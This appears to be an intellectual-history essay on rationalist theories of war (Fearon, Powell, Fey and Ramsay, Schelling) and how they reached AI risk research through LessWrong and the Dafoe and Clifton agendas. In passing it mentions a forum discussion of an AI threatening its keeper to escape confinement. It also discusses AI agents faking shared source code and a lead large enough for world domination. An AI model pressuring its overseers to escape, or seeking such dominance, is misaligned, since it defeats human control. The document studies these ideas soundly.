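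Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not enjoy gambling, meaning that each likes half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thought most leaders met this condition and named Hitler as a possible exception. The prize must also be divisible. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explained many wars, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

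### Private information and the reason to lie

The range is no help to a state that doesn't know where it ends. Private information is something one party knows about its strength, costs or resolve that the other does not. Suppose A still has a 0.6 chance of winning and a cost of 0.1. A makes one demand, and B must either accept it or fight. A doesn't know whether B is tough, with a cost of 0.05, or weak, with a cost of 0.35. A tough B will let A have up to 0.65, and a weak B up to 0.95.

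A can demand 0.65, which either type accepts, or 0.95, which only a weak B accepts. If the chance that B is tough is *q*, the larger demand leads to war with that probability and gives A only 0.5. A's average payoff from it is

0.5*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*) = 0.95 − 0.45*q*

This is more than 0.65 if *q* is below two thirds. So if A thinks the two types are equally likely, it makes the larger demand, which yields 0.725 on average but carries an even chance of war. If B turns out to be tough, they fight, even though both would have preferred to agree on 0.6.

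A can't learn B's type by asking, because a weak B would also claim to be tough. It would keep 0.05 of the prize if it admitted its weakness, but 0.35 if it passed for tough. Fearon proved that, in this kind of bargaining, free announcements leave A's demand and the risk of war unchanged, provided A does not choose its demand at random. The war therefore requires both A's ignorance and a reason for B to misrepresent itself.

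B can do better by taking a step that a weak B would be reluctant to copy, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public promise that its leaders would suffer for breaking. A tough B loses 0.05 from war and a weak B loses 0.35, so a step that raises the risk of war deters the weak type more. But this risk is what makes the signal informative, so a state trying to show that it will fight can bring on the war it hoped to avoid.

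Fearon uses the crisis of July 1914 as an example. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not stand for military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had already told his ambassador in London to expect bluster from St Petersburg. German leaders, for their part, didn't want the British public or their own Social Democrats to see how firmly they had backed Austria. That made them reluctant to ask London directly what it would do, and the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to give a stronger warning.

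States can also hold private information about who would win. If A's estimate of its chances and B's estimate of its own add up to more than 1, the range of deals both prefer to war shrinks, and it disappears when the excess is larger than the total cost of war. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't usefully share this with the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe claims about the quality of its troops and could have used any details of its plan to defend themselves.

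Fearon's argument here relies on a strict idea of rationality, which he took from the economist John Harsanyi. Two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so only private information can explain a disagreement between them. Fearon saw that this fits the historical record badly. If rational leaders disagreed because each side had secrets, they should sometimes have concluded from an opponent's refusal to back down that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way about their chances of victory, though they often revised their view of an opponent's resolve. He concluded that people's limited ability to work through complicated evidence might explain more disagreements about power than military secrets do. Jervis had already studied misperception in a 1976 book.

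The theory also has trouble predicting particular wars. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that adding what is missing makes the outbreak of war partly a matter of chance. In the example above, an observer who knew A's beliefs could predict that it would demand 0.95, but couldn't predict the war without knowing B's type. If the observer could easily learn B's type, A probably could too, and it would not have needed to gamble.

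### Shifting power and promises that cannot last

States can fail to reach a settlement even when neither has any secrets. A commitment problem arises when a deal that would leave both better off fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Suppose a prize of 1 is at stake in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war takes the prize in both. State A's chance of winning is 0.7 now but will fall to 0.3 in the second period, and a war at either time reduces A's total payoff by 0.1.

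If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the most B can give it in the first period is the entire prize, worth 1. In the second period, A could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so B doesn't need to offer more than that. Peace gives A at most 1.2 in total, so A attacks.

Yet both would prefer some peaceful divisions to this war. If B let A have 0.7 in each period, A would get 1.4 in total and B 0.6. If war also costs B 0.1, B expects only 0.5 from fighting now. B would therefore be willing to promise A this division, but in the second period it would do better to cut A's share to 0.2, and no court can enforce the promise. A would have no reason to attack if its decline were smaller. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.5, for example, peace could give it as much as 1.4.

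In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, and need not fear an attack by the rising state. Both sides agree about their relative power and understand each other's motives. The rising state may even want to limit its own growth to avoid being attacked. Fearon suggests that European diplomacy sometimes worked this way when a state that had gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains.

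German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise not to. But the Germans also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give in over Serbia. Fearon therefore treats the expected shift in power as a reason they accepted a high risk of war, and doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself.

Territory can create the same problem, because land given up today may make the next demand harder to resist. In 1939 Stalin wanted small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused partly because it didn't trust him to stop there, and the two countries fought a war both had wanted to avoid.

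The temptation to strike first is a commitment problem too. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. Each state must now prefer the settlement to a surprise attack of its own, so the range narrows to

*p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share is between 0.55 and 0.65. If surprise matters more and the chances are 0.75 and 0.45, A won't hold back for less than 0.65 and B won't let it have more than 0.55, so under any division at least one side gains by attacking first. Wohlstetter and Schelling had wanted to preserve crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first.

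Fearon thought first-strike advantages were more likely to narrow the bargaining range than to eliminate it, leaving less room for mistakes about the other side's resolve. In 1914, European leaders seem to have held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July.

### From three causes of war to two

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) accepted the bargaining approach but thought researchers had relied too much on private information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, for example, the fighters usually know a good deal about each other. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

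Britain's path to war with Germany was also hard to explain with the standard models. In those models, a state that knew exactly what its opponent would settle for would always concede it rather than fight, however much it was. But in 1939, the more British leaders learned about Hitler's aims, the less willing they were to satisfy him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

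Powell argued that indivisible stakes, which Fearon had allowed in principle as a separate explanation for wars without private information, are another commitment problem. Suppose that A and B both want a throne that is worth 1 to each and that only one can have. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side suffers damage worth 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. They could instead draw lots, with a 0.6 chance that A gets the throne. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so each is better off by 0.1 because they avoid the damage of war.

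A lottery that gives each state the same chance of winning as a war would is better than fighting, even when leaders enjoy gambling or striking first brings large advantages. The bargaining range therefore never disappears in Powell's sense, but the states may have no way of holding each other to an agreement within it. The loser of the lottery, for example, may decide to fight anyway. Powell compares this with arbitration between two companies, which saves them the cost of a trial only if the loser can't then go to court. He concluded that there are two broad rationalist explanations of war, private information and commitment problems.

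Powell also found a common cause in Fearon's three kinds of commitment problem. In each, power shifts too quickly for the side that is gaining it to buy off the other. This is obvious in preventive war, but power also shifts when a state gives up strategic territory, which strengthens its rival, or chooses to talk when it could have attacked, which gives the other side the first-strike advantage. Powell showed that bargaining must fail if the rising side's payoff from fighting grows by more than peace would save.

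In the two-period example, fighting now is worth 1.3 to A and 0.5 to B, out of a total of 2, so peace would save 0.2. Fighting in the second period would be worth 0.6 to B, a rise of only 0.1, which is less than peace would save. War is therefore avoidable under some bargaining rules. If A made the second-period offer, it could demand 0.4 and get as much as 1.4 from peace, more than the 1.3 from fighting now. But if A's chance of winning fell to 0.1, fighting in the second period would be worth 0.8 to B. That rise of 0.3 is more than peace would save, so A would attack now no matter who made the offers.

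Powell described another route to war that involves no shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a government may compare that endless expense with the cost of one war that removes the threat. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that if the United States had to stay permanently ready to inflict the greater loss on the Soviet Union, the cost would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

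A shift in power may explain how a war starts but not how it ends, a gap that Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticized in existing accounts of the commitment problem. If two states fight because neither can trust a settlement, a theory must also explain how fighting makes a later settlement trustworthy. Complete victory would remove the problem by leaving nobody to bargain with, but in many wars both sides survive.

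### Can a better procedure guarantee peace?

Most results about private information came from analyzing one bargaining game at a time. In the earlier example, A risked war partly because the rules let it make a single final demand. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), asked what would remain true under any procedure, including mediation, arbitration, or many rounds of offers. They assumed only that a dispute ends in a settlement or a war, that settlements waste nothing, and that either side can reject a settlement and fight.

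A theorem called the revelation principle made it unnecessary to examine every possible procedure. If a complicated procedure produces an outcome in equilibrium, a simple one can produce it too. In the simple procedure, each side reports its private information under rules that give it no reason to lie. So if no simple procedure of this kind guarantees peace, no procedure does.

When each side's only secret is how much it minds fighting, some procedure can always guarantee peace. In the example with a tough or weak B, an arbitrator could propose that A get 0.6 and B get 0.4. Fighting would give A 0.5, a tough B 0.35 and a weak B 0.05, so all of them would accept. But if peace is guaranteed, a tough B can't expect a better settlement than a weak B. If it could, a weak B would pretend to be tough, since doing so would carry no risk of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that states that mind fighting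 less do better than those that mind it more only where there is some chance of war.

Peace is harder to guarantee when each side's strength is private information. Suppose each state knows the costs of war and its own strength, but not the other's strength. Averaging over its opponent's possible strengths, the strongest type of A expects to win with probability 0.7, and the strongest type of B with probability 0.6. With costs of 0.1 each, the strongest A needs at least 0.6 of the prize to keep the peace, and the strongest B needs at least 0.5. Weaker types can imitate the strongest, so every type of A must expect at least 0.6 and every type of B at least 0.5. These shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so peace cannot be guaranteed.

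Some procedure can guarantee peace in such a case only if

*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>A</sub> + *P*<sub>B</sub> − 1

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the chances of victory that the strongest type of each side expects. Here the right-hand side is 0.3. Costs of 0.15 each would just be enough, with A receiving 0.55 and B 0.45 whatever their actual strength. A third party could also make up the difference, which with costs of 0.1 each would take a subsidy of 0.1. If neither happens, war still isn't certain, but no procedure can rule it out. And even where the condition holds, a badly chosen procedure may still lead to war.

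These results depend on each side being able to start a war alone. Fey and Ramsay had argued earlier that when both sides must choose to fight, rational states won't go to war just because both are optimistic, since each would learn something from the other's willingness to fight. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) replied with a broader account of how mutual optimism can lead to war. The assumption that one side can start a war alone seems to fit most crises better. Japan, for example, started a war with the United States on its own by attacking Pearl Harbor.

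### What Fearon took from Schelling

Fearon cites Schelling once, in a footnote about preemptive war. The footnote refers to the chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and its next sentence cites a 1989 article in which Powell argued that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. In the main text, Fearon sets aside the case in which neither state wants to attack unless it expects the other to, because he thought two governments that both wanted peace could easily solve that problem by talking. But Schelling's simplest model hadn't produced a spiral of fear either. Schelling got one only by adding warning systems that make mistakes, which Fearon doesn't discuss.

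Other parts of the article resemble Schelling's work without citing him. Schelling also had a bargaining range, but Fearon credits James Morrow with introducing it into expected-utility theories of war in 1985. Fearon's point that a state may show its resolve by running a real risk of war is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. For this point he cites later mathematical work, including Barry Nalebuff's article on brinkmanship and Powell's book on nuclear deterrence. Fearon may well have picked up some of Schelling's ideas from these authors, though by the 1990s he could have found them almost anywhere in the field. He wrote that both of his own mechanisms could already be found in the literature in various forms.

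Fearon used commitment for a different purpose than Schelling did. In Schelling's example, a house buyer gains by binding himself, and the danger comes when both parties do it at once. In Fearon's account, a rising state would like to bind itself but can't, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling's closest example is the kidnapper's prisoner, who has no way to make his promise of silence binding.

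Fearon also left out the threats that had most interested the nuclear strategists. In his model, a state fights when it expects to gain more from war than from accepting the offer, so self-interest is enough to make its threats believable. But suppose each side would lose five times the prize's value in a war. Either would then give up the whole prize rather than fight, and whichever made the final demand would get everything. The model doesn't explain how a state gets to make the final demand, or how it convinces anyone that it would carry out such a ruinous threat. Schelling had spent much of his book on those questions.

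Powell was more explicit about where the approach came from. In the first footnote of his 2006 article, he traces formal work on war as bargaining back at least to page 5 of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

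## How the ideas reached AI risk researchers, 2009–2019

Powell could trace the bargaining model to a page of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* because he worked in a discipline that had argued over the book for decades. Some of the people who worried about AI came across Schelling in a less formal setting, LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and AI. In 2009 one of its users told the others to read him.

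### Schelling on LessWrong

In *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post online by the end of July 2009, cousin_it (2009) called the book the closest thing yet to "a martial art of rationality". He retold Schelling's story of the two parachutists, adding a prize for meeting and a twist in which the one who stays put has broken his own receiver on purpose. He quoted Schelling on debt collectors, blackmail and surprise attack, but didn't mention AI. He also described how he had once dealt with threats in his private life by making himself unreachable.

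In the comments, one reader asked what would happen if both parachutists had read Schelling. Another answered that they would then be playing Chicken, since each would want to be the one with the broken radio. A newcomer brought up the driver who rips out his steering wheel, and somebody added that it helps to do it first. One sceptic thought that in real life the saboteur would probably break his transmitter as well, or describe his hill so badly that his partner climbed a different one. Another complained that nobody had mentioned Vietnam, where Schelling had tried to put his theories into practice.

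Wei Dai, who was also writing about decision theory on the forum, asked why the United States hadn't announced in 1945 that it would use nuclear weapons against any country that tried to develop them. He reasoned that if everyone believed the threat, nobody would have to carry it out. Another user asked whether he would have bombed London, since Britain had a nuclear programme too. Dai replied that he would have tried secret diplomacy and, if all else failed, named a series of British sites and destroyed one a day. He expected the British to use "backward induction", working out the last move first and reasoning back from it, and so never start.

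But backward induction also makes the threat less credible. Once Britain had gone ahead, bombing an ally would have hurt the United States, and a president who weighed the consequences would probably not have carried out the threat. Dai's argument works only if the president has already bound himself to do so, and other users doubted that a government could do that. One of them remarked that these games are easy to win in your imagination, because you decide what a rational opponent must do.

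In February 2010, about seven months after cousin_it's post recommending Schelling, a commenter linked to it in a discussion of an AI that threatens its keeper to get out of confinement. Another commenter linked to it in March 2019, under a post on the game theory of blackmail.

Filan (2018), in *Insights From the Book 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, wrote that much of the book had by then become common knowledge on the forum. His two examples were focal points for people who can't communicate and the value of being able to commit to an act that seems irrational. He thought readers were less familiar with Schelling's claim that focal points also matter when people can talk to each other as they bargain. If Filan was right, someone in this community could use the idea of a binding commitment without having read the book, and might not think to cite it.

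Filan was an AI researcher who had read Schelling, and Dafoe and Clifton both cite a 2016 paper he co-wrote on agents that modify themselves. The citations don't show that either of them learned anything about Schelling from Filan.

### An argument about Fearon

Fearon's theory came up in a LessWrong discussion from the later 2010s about AI agents that can rewrite themselves. One participant thought that any two sufficiently advanced agents would end up at war because neither could trust the other's stated goals, since even the source code the other shared might be fake. Another replied that war wastes resources and happens only because the two sides disagree about who would win. He thought sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources to match.

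That reminded a third participant of Fearon, who had found two main reasons why rational states fight: private information and commitment problems. The second participant had ignored commitment problems, and it wasn't obvious that a superintelligent agent could bind itself to an agreement. Agents also wouldn't necessarily share what they knew, since each would have reason to keep secrets and exaggerate its strength where war was a real possibility. The third participant also pointed out that Fearon treats a state as a single actor, but the part of a government that chooses war may collect the gains while others suffer the losses. He saw no reason why a superintelligence couldn't be divided in the same way.

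The second participant replied that the agents could agree on some other way to predict the outcome, such as a simulated war or a real one confined to 1 per cent of the universe, and bind themselves in advance to accept the result. This is close to Powell's lottery for a prize that can't be divided. Clifton included a simulated war in his 2020 agenda and credited the underlying case to Powell, so he didn't need the forum discussion to arrive at the idea. The forum participant may well have thought of it without having read Powell.

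The critic suspected that agents who knew too little about each other to reach a settlement might also know too little to agree on a procedure. He suggested testing this with a game in which one player privately learns its cost of war, and the players can agree to reveal information before bargaining. He said political scientists might already have something similar, but he didn't know their literature well enough to be sure.

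In the critic's game, only the cost of war is secret, and Fey and Ramsay had shown in 2011 that some procedure can guarantee peace in that case. Their less hopeful result, for secrets about strength, assumes that a state can lie about its strength. The second participant thought AI agents could avoid this problem, because an agent with a hidden advantage could agree to an inspection once the other had committed to compensate it for whatever the inspection found. Somebody objected that the other agent might have to reveal its source code to prove its commitment, and would then lose its own secrets.

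The second participant turned out to have a very demanding standard for "sufficiently rational", and thought that such agents should be able to bind themselves. That removes commitment problems by definition and leaves only private information to argue about. He also admitted that people knew almost nothing about bargaining between AIs and he had seen hardly any progress in a decade. The exchange is good evidence that Fearon's theory had reached the forum before 2020, but it doesn't show that anyone there had followed the theory's later development, or that Clifton read the discussion.

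### Nuclear history and AI races

In 2009, the year of the Schelling recommendation, Carl Shulman wrote about arms control and intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves AI. He later wrote a model of competing AI developers with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom, published as a technical report in 2013. In the model, developers race to build a new technology, and each is tempted to neglect safety to get there first.

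In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. To judge whether a group with such a lead would use it, he considered the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The Americans could have threatened to strike any country that tried to build its own, or negotiated a world authority with a nuclear monopoly. The first option closely resembles the one Dai had raised on LessWrong. But people had debated preventive war in the 1940s, and commenters under the Schelling post knew that von Neumann had favoured it, so Bostrom and Dai could easily have come to the question independently.

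In the late 1950s, Schelling and Wohlstetter were writing about how to keep the peace between two governments that could each do the other terrible harm. The nuclear monopoly is a different problem. A government with a decisive advantage wouldn't need to fear retaliation, so much of the theory of stable deterrence wouldn't apply to it.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had studied reputation as a motive for war before he took up AI. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), began as a draft in July 2017 and reached its first full version in August 2018. It covers far more than conflict, including unemployment, surveillance and the design of global institutions. It cites no work by Schelling, Fearon, Powell or Jervis.

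Yet he uses their ideas. He warns that AI could tempt a great power into preventive war by creating extreme first-strike advantages or shifts in power, both of which Fearon had analysed as commitment problems. He asks whether AI will favour attack or defence, and whether outsiders will be able to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, which are the two conditions in Jervis's account of the security dilemma. He lists the security of nuclear retaliation, one of Wohlstetter's concerns, among the things AI might change. He also writes of states' ability to overcome "commitment problems and the security dilemma" without citing a source for either term.

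Given his training, Dafoe very probably knew this literature, even though his footnotes might suggest otherwise. By 2018 these were ordinary terms in international relations, and a specialist could use them without recalling where he had first met them. Dafoe also warns that some of his sentences summarise a large body of thought, and he refers readers to a separate syllabus on AI and international security. The people he thanks include three political scientists who study crises or international cooperation, Kenneth Schultz, Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager. His agenda is therefore strong evidence that rationalist war theory had reached AI governance by 2018, but it doesn't show which books had introduced the theory to the field.

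He also asked whether AI could help solve commitment problems if states wrote costly commitments into contracts that an AI would adjudicate. The older writers had no reason to ask this. He thought such contracts might matter most between great powers, which have no strong legal system above them to enforce a promise.

When Dafoe does cite work on nuclear weapons, it is usually about institutions, accidents or recent technology. He cites Scott Sagan's book on nuclear accidents and the organisations that have to prevent them. He also cites a 2018 RAND report on AI and the risk of nuclear war, published half a century after the period in which RAND shaped strategic theory.

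His main historical question is what AI governance can learn from attempts to control nuclear weapons. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority failed, while the arms control effort that led to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles succeeded. He cites a 1992 article by Emanuel Adler on how communities of experts developed and spread the idea of nuclear arms control. Schelling was one of the experts who developed it, so the citation links to his work indirectly.

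From this history Dafoe draws four kinds of international body, each with more power than the last:

- an agency that sets common safety standards
- one that also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violations
- one strong enough to enforce the rules itself
- one that controls the dangerous technology itself and has a monopoly on it, as the planners of 1946 had intended for atomic energy

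He thought the first was almost certainly worth pursuing. The fourth would require the great powers to give up control of a technology with military value, and he asked what could persuade them to do that.

Dafoe also suggested six conditions that make an agreement on AI more likely: both sides see a strong interest in agreeing, they already trust each other, they share an idea of what compliance means, compliance is easy to verify, neither side would lose much if the other cheated, and neither would gain much by cheating. The last two are close to Jervis's conditions for cooperation. Dafoe judged AI less promising than other fields on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first two, partly because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

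Dafoe drew on economics as well as nuclear history to think about the AI race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modeled how racing affects safety. Dafoe asked whether a race is generally more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, and cited a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. He treated the nuclear arms race as one of several analogies, along with patent races and the spread of electricity, and wanted to know where each one fails.

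### The group that became CLR

Clifton connects CLR's work directly to the work on governance by citing Dafoe's agenda and saying that their interests overlap. The two are also connected through their acknowledgements. Dafoe thanks about forty people and Clifton about twenty, but only Carl Shulman and Matthijs Maas appear in both lists. Dafoe also cites a paper by Maas on accidents in complex AI systems.

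These two men commented on Clifton's drafts, but he doesn't record what they told him. The only passage credited to Shulman in Dafoe's agenda is about domestic politics, where reliable lie detection might reward politicians for being sincere. Either man could have passed on ideas from strategic history, but an acknowledgement isn't proof that he did.

Clifton developed parts of the agenda from the writings of Lukas Gloor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. Some of what they contributed comes from outside strategic theory. One of Clifton's examples, which he takes from Oesterheld, goes back to a 1983 magazine article by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, chosen for their rationality, each send in the letter C or D without consulting the others. Sending C adds $2 to each other person's payment, and sending D adds $5 to the sender's own.

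If all twenty send C, each gets $38. If all send D, each gets $5. A participant who considers only the effects of her own letter will send D, because it makes her $5 richer whatever the others do. The argument for C is that the participants reason alike, so her choice of C is evidence that the others have chosen it too. Schelling had also asked people to coordinate without talking, but mostly in cases where they wanted the same outcome. Here everyone is tempted to defect, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation doesn't require an option that stands out. In 2019, Treutlein built a bargaining model for this kind of cooperation. The example doesn't depend on Schelling's work, although the people who used it were also interested in the threats and commitments he had studied.

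Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (August 2019) looks much more like Schelling's work. It describes how agents may rush to bind themselves before others do, and end up bound to incompatible demands. Schelling had seen the same danger in his "cross my heart" society. Kokotajlo uses Chicken and the discarded steering wheel but doesn't name Schelling. The only RAND author's idea he mentions by name is John Nash's bargaining solution, in an example of two AI systems with different standards of fairness.

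Kokotajlo does not claim to have discovered the problem. He first wrote that people had been thinking about it since at least 2016, then corrected the year to 2009. Both the Schelling recommendation and a post by Dai on decision theory, which Clifton cites, date from that year. Kokotajlo credits Dai, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski with earlier descriptions of the version that concerned him most, in which agents bargain by predicting each other's reasoning. That version came out of the forum's work on decision theory. Its agents have a reason to hurry that Schelling's letter-writers lacked, because others may be adapting to their thoughts before they have finished thinking.

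The simpler version probably owes something to Schelling indirectly. Kokotajlo mentions a board game in which a friend announced a commitment to make him lose if he made a certain move. He says most people would think this unsporting, but "in rationalist gaming circles this sort of thing is normal and fun". If he learned about commitment from board games with friends, he would have had little reason to look for a book to cite.

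## What the research agendas of 2020–2026 cite

Kokotajlo described commitment races without naming Schelling. Clifton took up the problem five months later and cited both Kokotajlo and Schelling. His agenda has about 210 references, of which only nine are dated before 1970. Those nine include *The Strategy of Conflict* and Ellsberg's lecture on blackmail, the only RAND report in the list. Twelve references, all from 1995 or later, are works of rationalist war theory or experiments that test it. Clifton seems to have relied more on these later political scientists than on the Cold War strategists.

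### Fifteen texts and two agendas

The table below takes a fixed list of fifteen texts and gives the purpose for which two agendas cite each one. A count of references would show only which literature each agenda draws on most.

Seven of the texts date from the RAND era: Nash's 1953 article on threats, Schelling's two books, Wohlstetter's article on the balance of terror, Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*, Ellsberg's lecture, and *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin. Six belong to the later study of war: Jervis's 1976 book on misperception and his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Fearon's articles of 1994 and 1995, Powell's 2006 article, and Fey and Ramsay's 2011 article. Fearon's 1994 article is about audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down after a public threat. The last two are later works about the strategists: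 Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* and a 2017 essay in which the historian of economics E. Roy Weintraub reviewed work on game theory and Cold War ideas of rationality.

The table gives original dates, because authors often cite reprints. Kaplan's book came out in 1983, for example, but Clifton lists it under 1991. A dash in Clifton's column means the text is not in his references. Dafoe and colleagues cover many more topics, from machine translation to voting, so a dash in their column means only that they don't cite the text where they discuss commitment or coercion.

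The table covers only these two agendas from 2020. It leaves out ARCHES, an agenda on existential safety that Andrew Critch and David Krueger published the same year, as well as *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) and CLR's newer agenda on safe Pareto improvements. It therefore can't show whether researchers cited the older texts more or less often as the field grew.

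| Text | Clifton, January 2020 | Dafoe and colleagues, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, 1953 | Games in which players can commit themselves | — |
| Wohlstetter, 1959 | — | — |
| Schelling, *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960 | How to make commitments credible; why agents bind themselves | How far players' interests align (almost certainly this book) |
| Kahn, 1960 | — | — |
| Schelling and Halperin, 1961 | — | — |
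| Schelling, *Arms and Influence*, 1966 | — | — |
| Ellsberg, 1968 | Further reading on coercive threats | — |
| Jervis, 1976 | Offence–defence theory | — |
| Jervis, 1978 | Social dilemmas between states; offence–defence theory | — |
| Kaplan, 1983 | Harm from formal methods in Cold War strategy | — |
| Fearon, 1994 | — | — |
| Fearon, 1995 | Three causes of war between rational agents | Why cooperation between rational agents fails |
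| Powell, 2006 | Indivisible stakes; credibility of settlements | Why cooperation fails; indivisible stakes |
| Fey and Ramsay, 2011 | The term "peaceful mechanism"; when peace is possible | — |
| Weintraub, 2017 | Influence of game theory on policy | — |

Five texts in the table have no entry in either column, and four of them are by nuclear strategists. Both agendas cite Fearon's 1995 article and Powell's, and use them for much the same purpose.

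### What Clifton took from the theory of war

Clifton's basic account of why rational agents fight comes from Fearon. Clifton writes that Fearon defends three explanations as the most plausible: the agents can't commit to a settlement, they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. This makes Fearon sound surer of the third explanation than he was, since he doubted that indivisible stakes explained many wars. Clifton then cites Powell to set that explanation aside, which leaves the two that Fearon had preferred.

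Clifton cites Powell with a page number, which he gives for hardly any other source. In that passage, Powell discusses a lottery for a prize that can't be divided. Clifton turns it into an example in which two countries trust a simulator to estimate each side's chance of winning and to draw the winner. In the first of his two payoff tables, each country can surrender or fight. In the second, he replaces "fight" with "simulated fight", so a country that loses the draw can't reject the result.

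Powell had classed indivisible stakes as a commitment problem because the loser of a draw for them may decide to fight anyway. Clifton leaves this step out of his example. He does keep commitment as one of his two remaining causes, and he later cites Powell again on the credibility of negotiated settlements.

Fey and Ramsay had the clearest influence on the agenda. Clifton says in a footnote that he borrowed the term "peaceful bargaining mechanisms" from them, and he titled the section that proposes remedies "Peaceful bargaining strategies". For Fey and Ramsay, a peaceful mechanism is a rule that gives each side a payoff for every combination of private information the two might hold, and never produces a war. Clifton's looser definition covers strategies that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to strategies that lead to it.

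Clifton also reports their result that, when each side's strength is secret, a settlement can guarantee peace only if war is costly enough. He notes that this may be hard to apply because it assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs about how strong each might be, and agree on how likely each would be to win at any given strengths. If they disagree on either, they first have to settle on an estimate. Each side gains from an estimate that favours it, so they may fail to agree on one for the same reasons they failed to agree on the prize. They could let a third party make the estimate from public data, but then they would have to agree on whom to trust. On this problem he cites two studies of mediation, from 2003 and 2006.

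Clifton also worries that each side's cost of war is probably secret too. He doesn't mention Fey and Ramsay's earlier result that some procedure can always guarantee peace when costs are the only secret. That result wouldn't have reassured him much, because he has in mind parties that hide both their costs and their strength.

Clifton uses Jervis for narrower purposes. He cites the 1978 article as an influential treatment of the security dilemma that discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and similar games. He cites it again, with Jervis's book on misperception, for the theory that conflict depends on whether attacking or defending works better. The article is an obvious source for that theory, but the book is mostly about how leaders misread each other, and Clifton doesn't cite it for that.

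Clifton's references do not include Fearon's work on audience costs. That work is relevant to conflicts among people and governments that use AI as a tool, which Clifton also wanted to understand. Such a government could still make a threat credible by announcing it in public, as Schelling had noted. The work may seem irrelevant to software itself, which has no voters to punish it for backing down.

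### Where the strategists appear, and where they don't

Clifton cites *The Strategy of Conflict* twice. He first refers readers to it for ways of making a commitment credible. Much later in the agenda, in a part about agents with limited computing power, he cites Schelling and two later writers for the claim that a rational agent may want to bind itself, for instance so that others can't exploit it. He adds that an agent may hesitate to do so if it suspects that its model of the world is wrong.

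Schelling's house buyer bets that he won't pay more than $16,000, which helps him only if the seller will accept that price. If the seller would refuse anything below $17,000, the buyer loses the house because of the bet. A bargainer could use Ellsberg's arithmetic to work out how likely success must be before a commitment is worth making, but not to decide what to do if he distrusted the model that gave him the probability. Clifton wanted a theory for that case, and suggested starting from economists' work on decisions with unknown probabilities and from robust control theory, which deals with controlling a system when the model of it may be wrong.

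In another passage, Clifton asks how much society would change if people could make any commitment they liked and have others believe it. He observes that the law doesn't usually let people who make a threat ask to be locked up if they fail to carry it out, and he wonders whether any places have had different rules and what happened there. Schelling had imagined a society in which people could make such commitments in his "cross my heart" example. Clifton doesn't mention the example, although it is in the book he cites. He may have known it and not thought it worth a reference, or he may have known the book mainly as the standard source on credibility.

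Clifton's agenda cites Ellsberg only once, in brackets, as further reading on coercive threats, alongside a 2007 conference paper on commitment and extortion. A reader could work out Ellsberg's critical risk from Clifton's threat game, but Clifton doesn't use the concept. The citation may not have been his idea, because he based that part of the agenda on notes by Caspar Oesterheld. The part that cites Kaplan, Weintraub and Jervis's book draws a good deal on notes by Lukas Gloor. A reference in this agenda therefore shows that somebody in the group knew of a text, but not necessarily that Clifton had read it.

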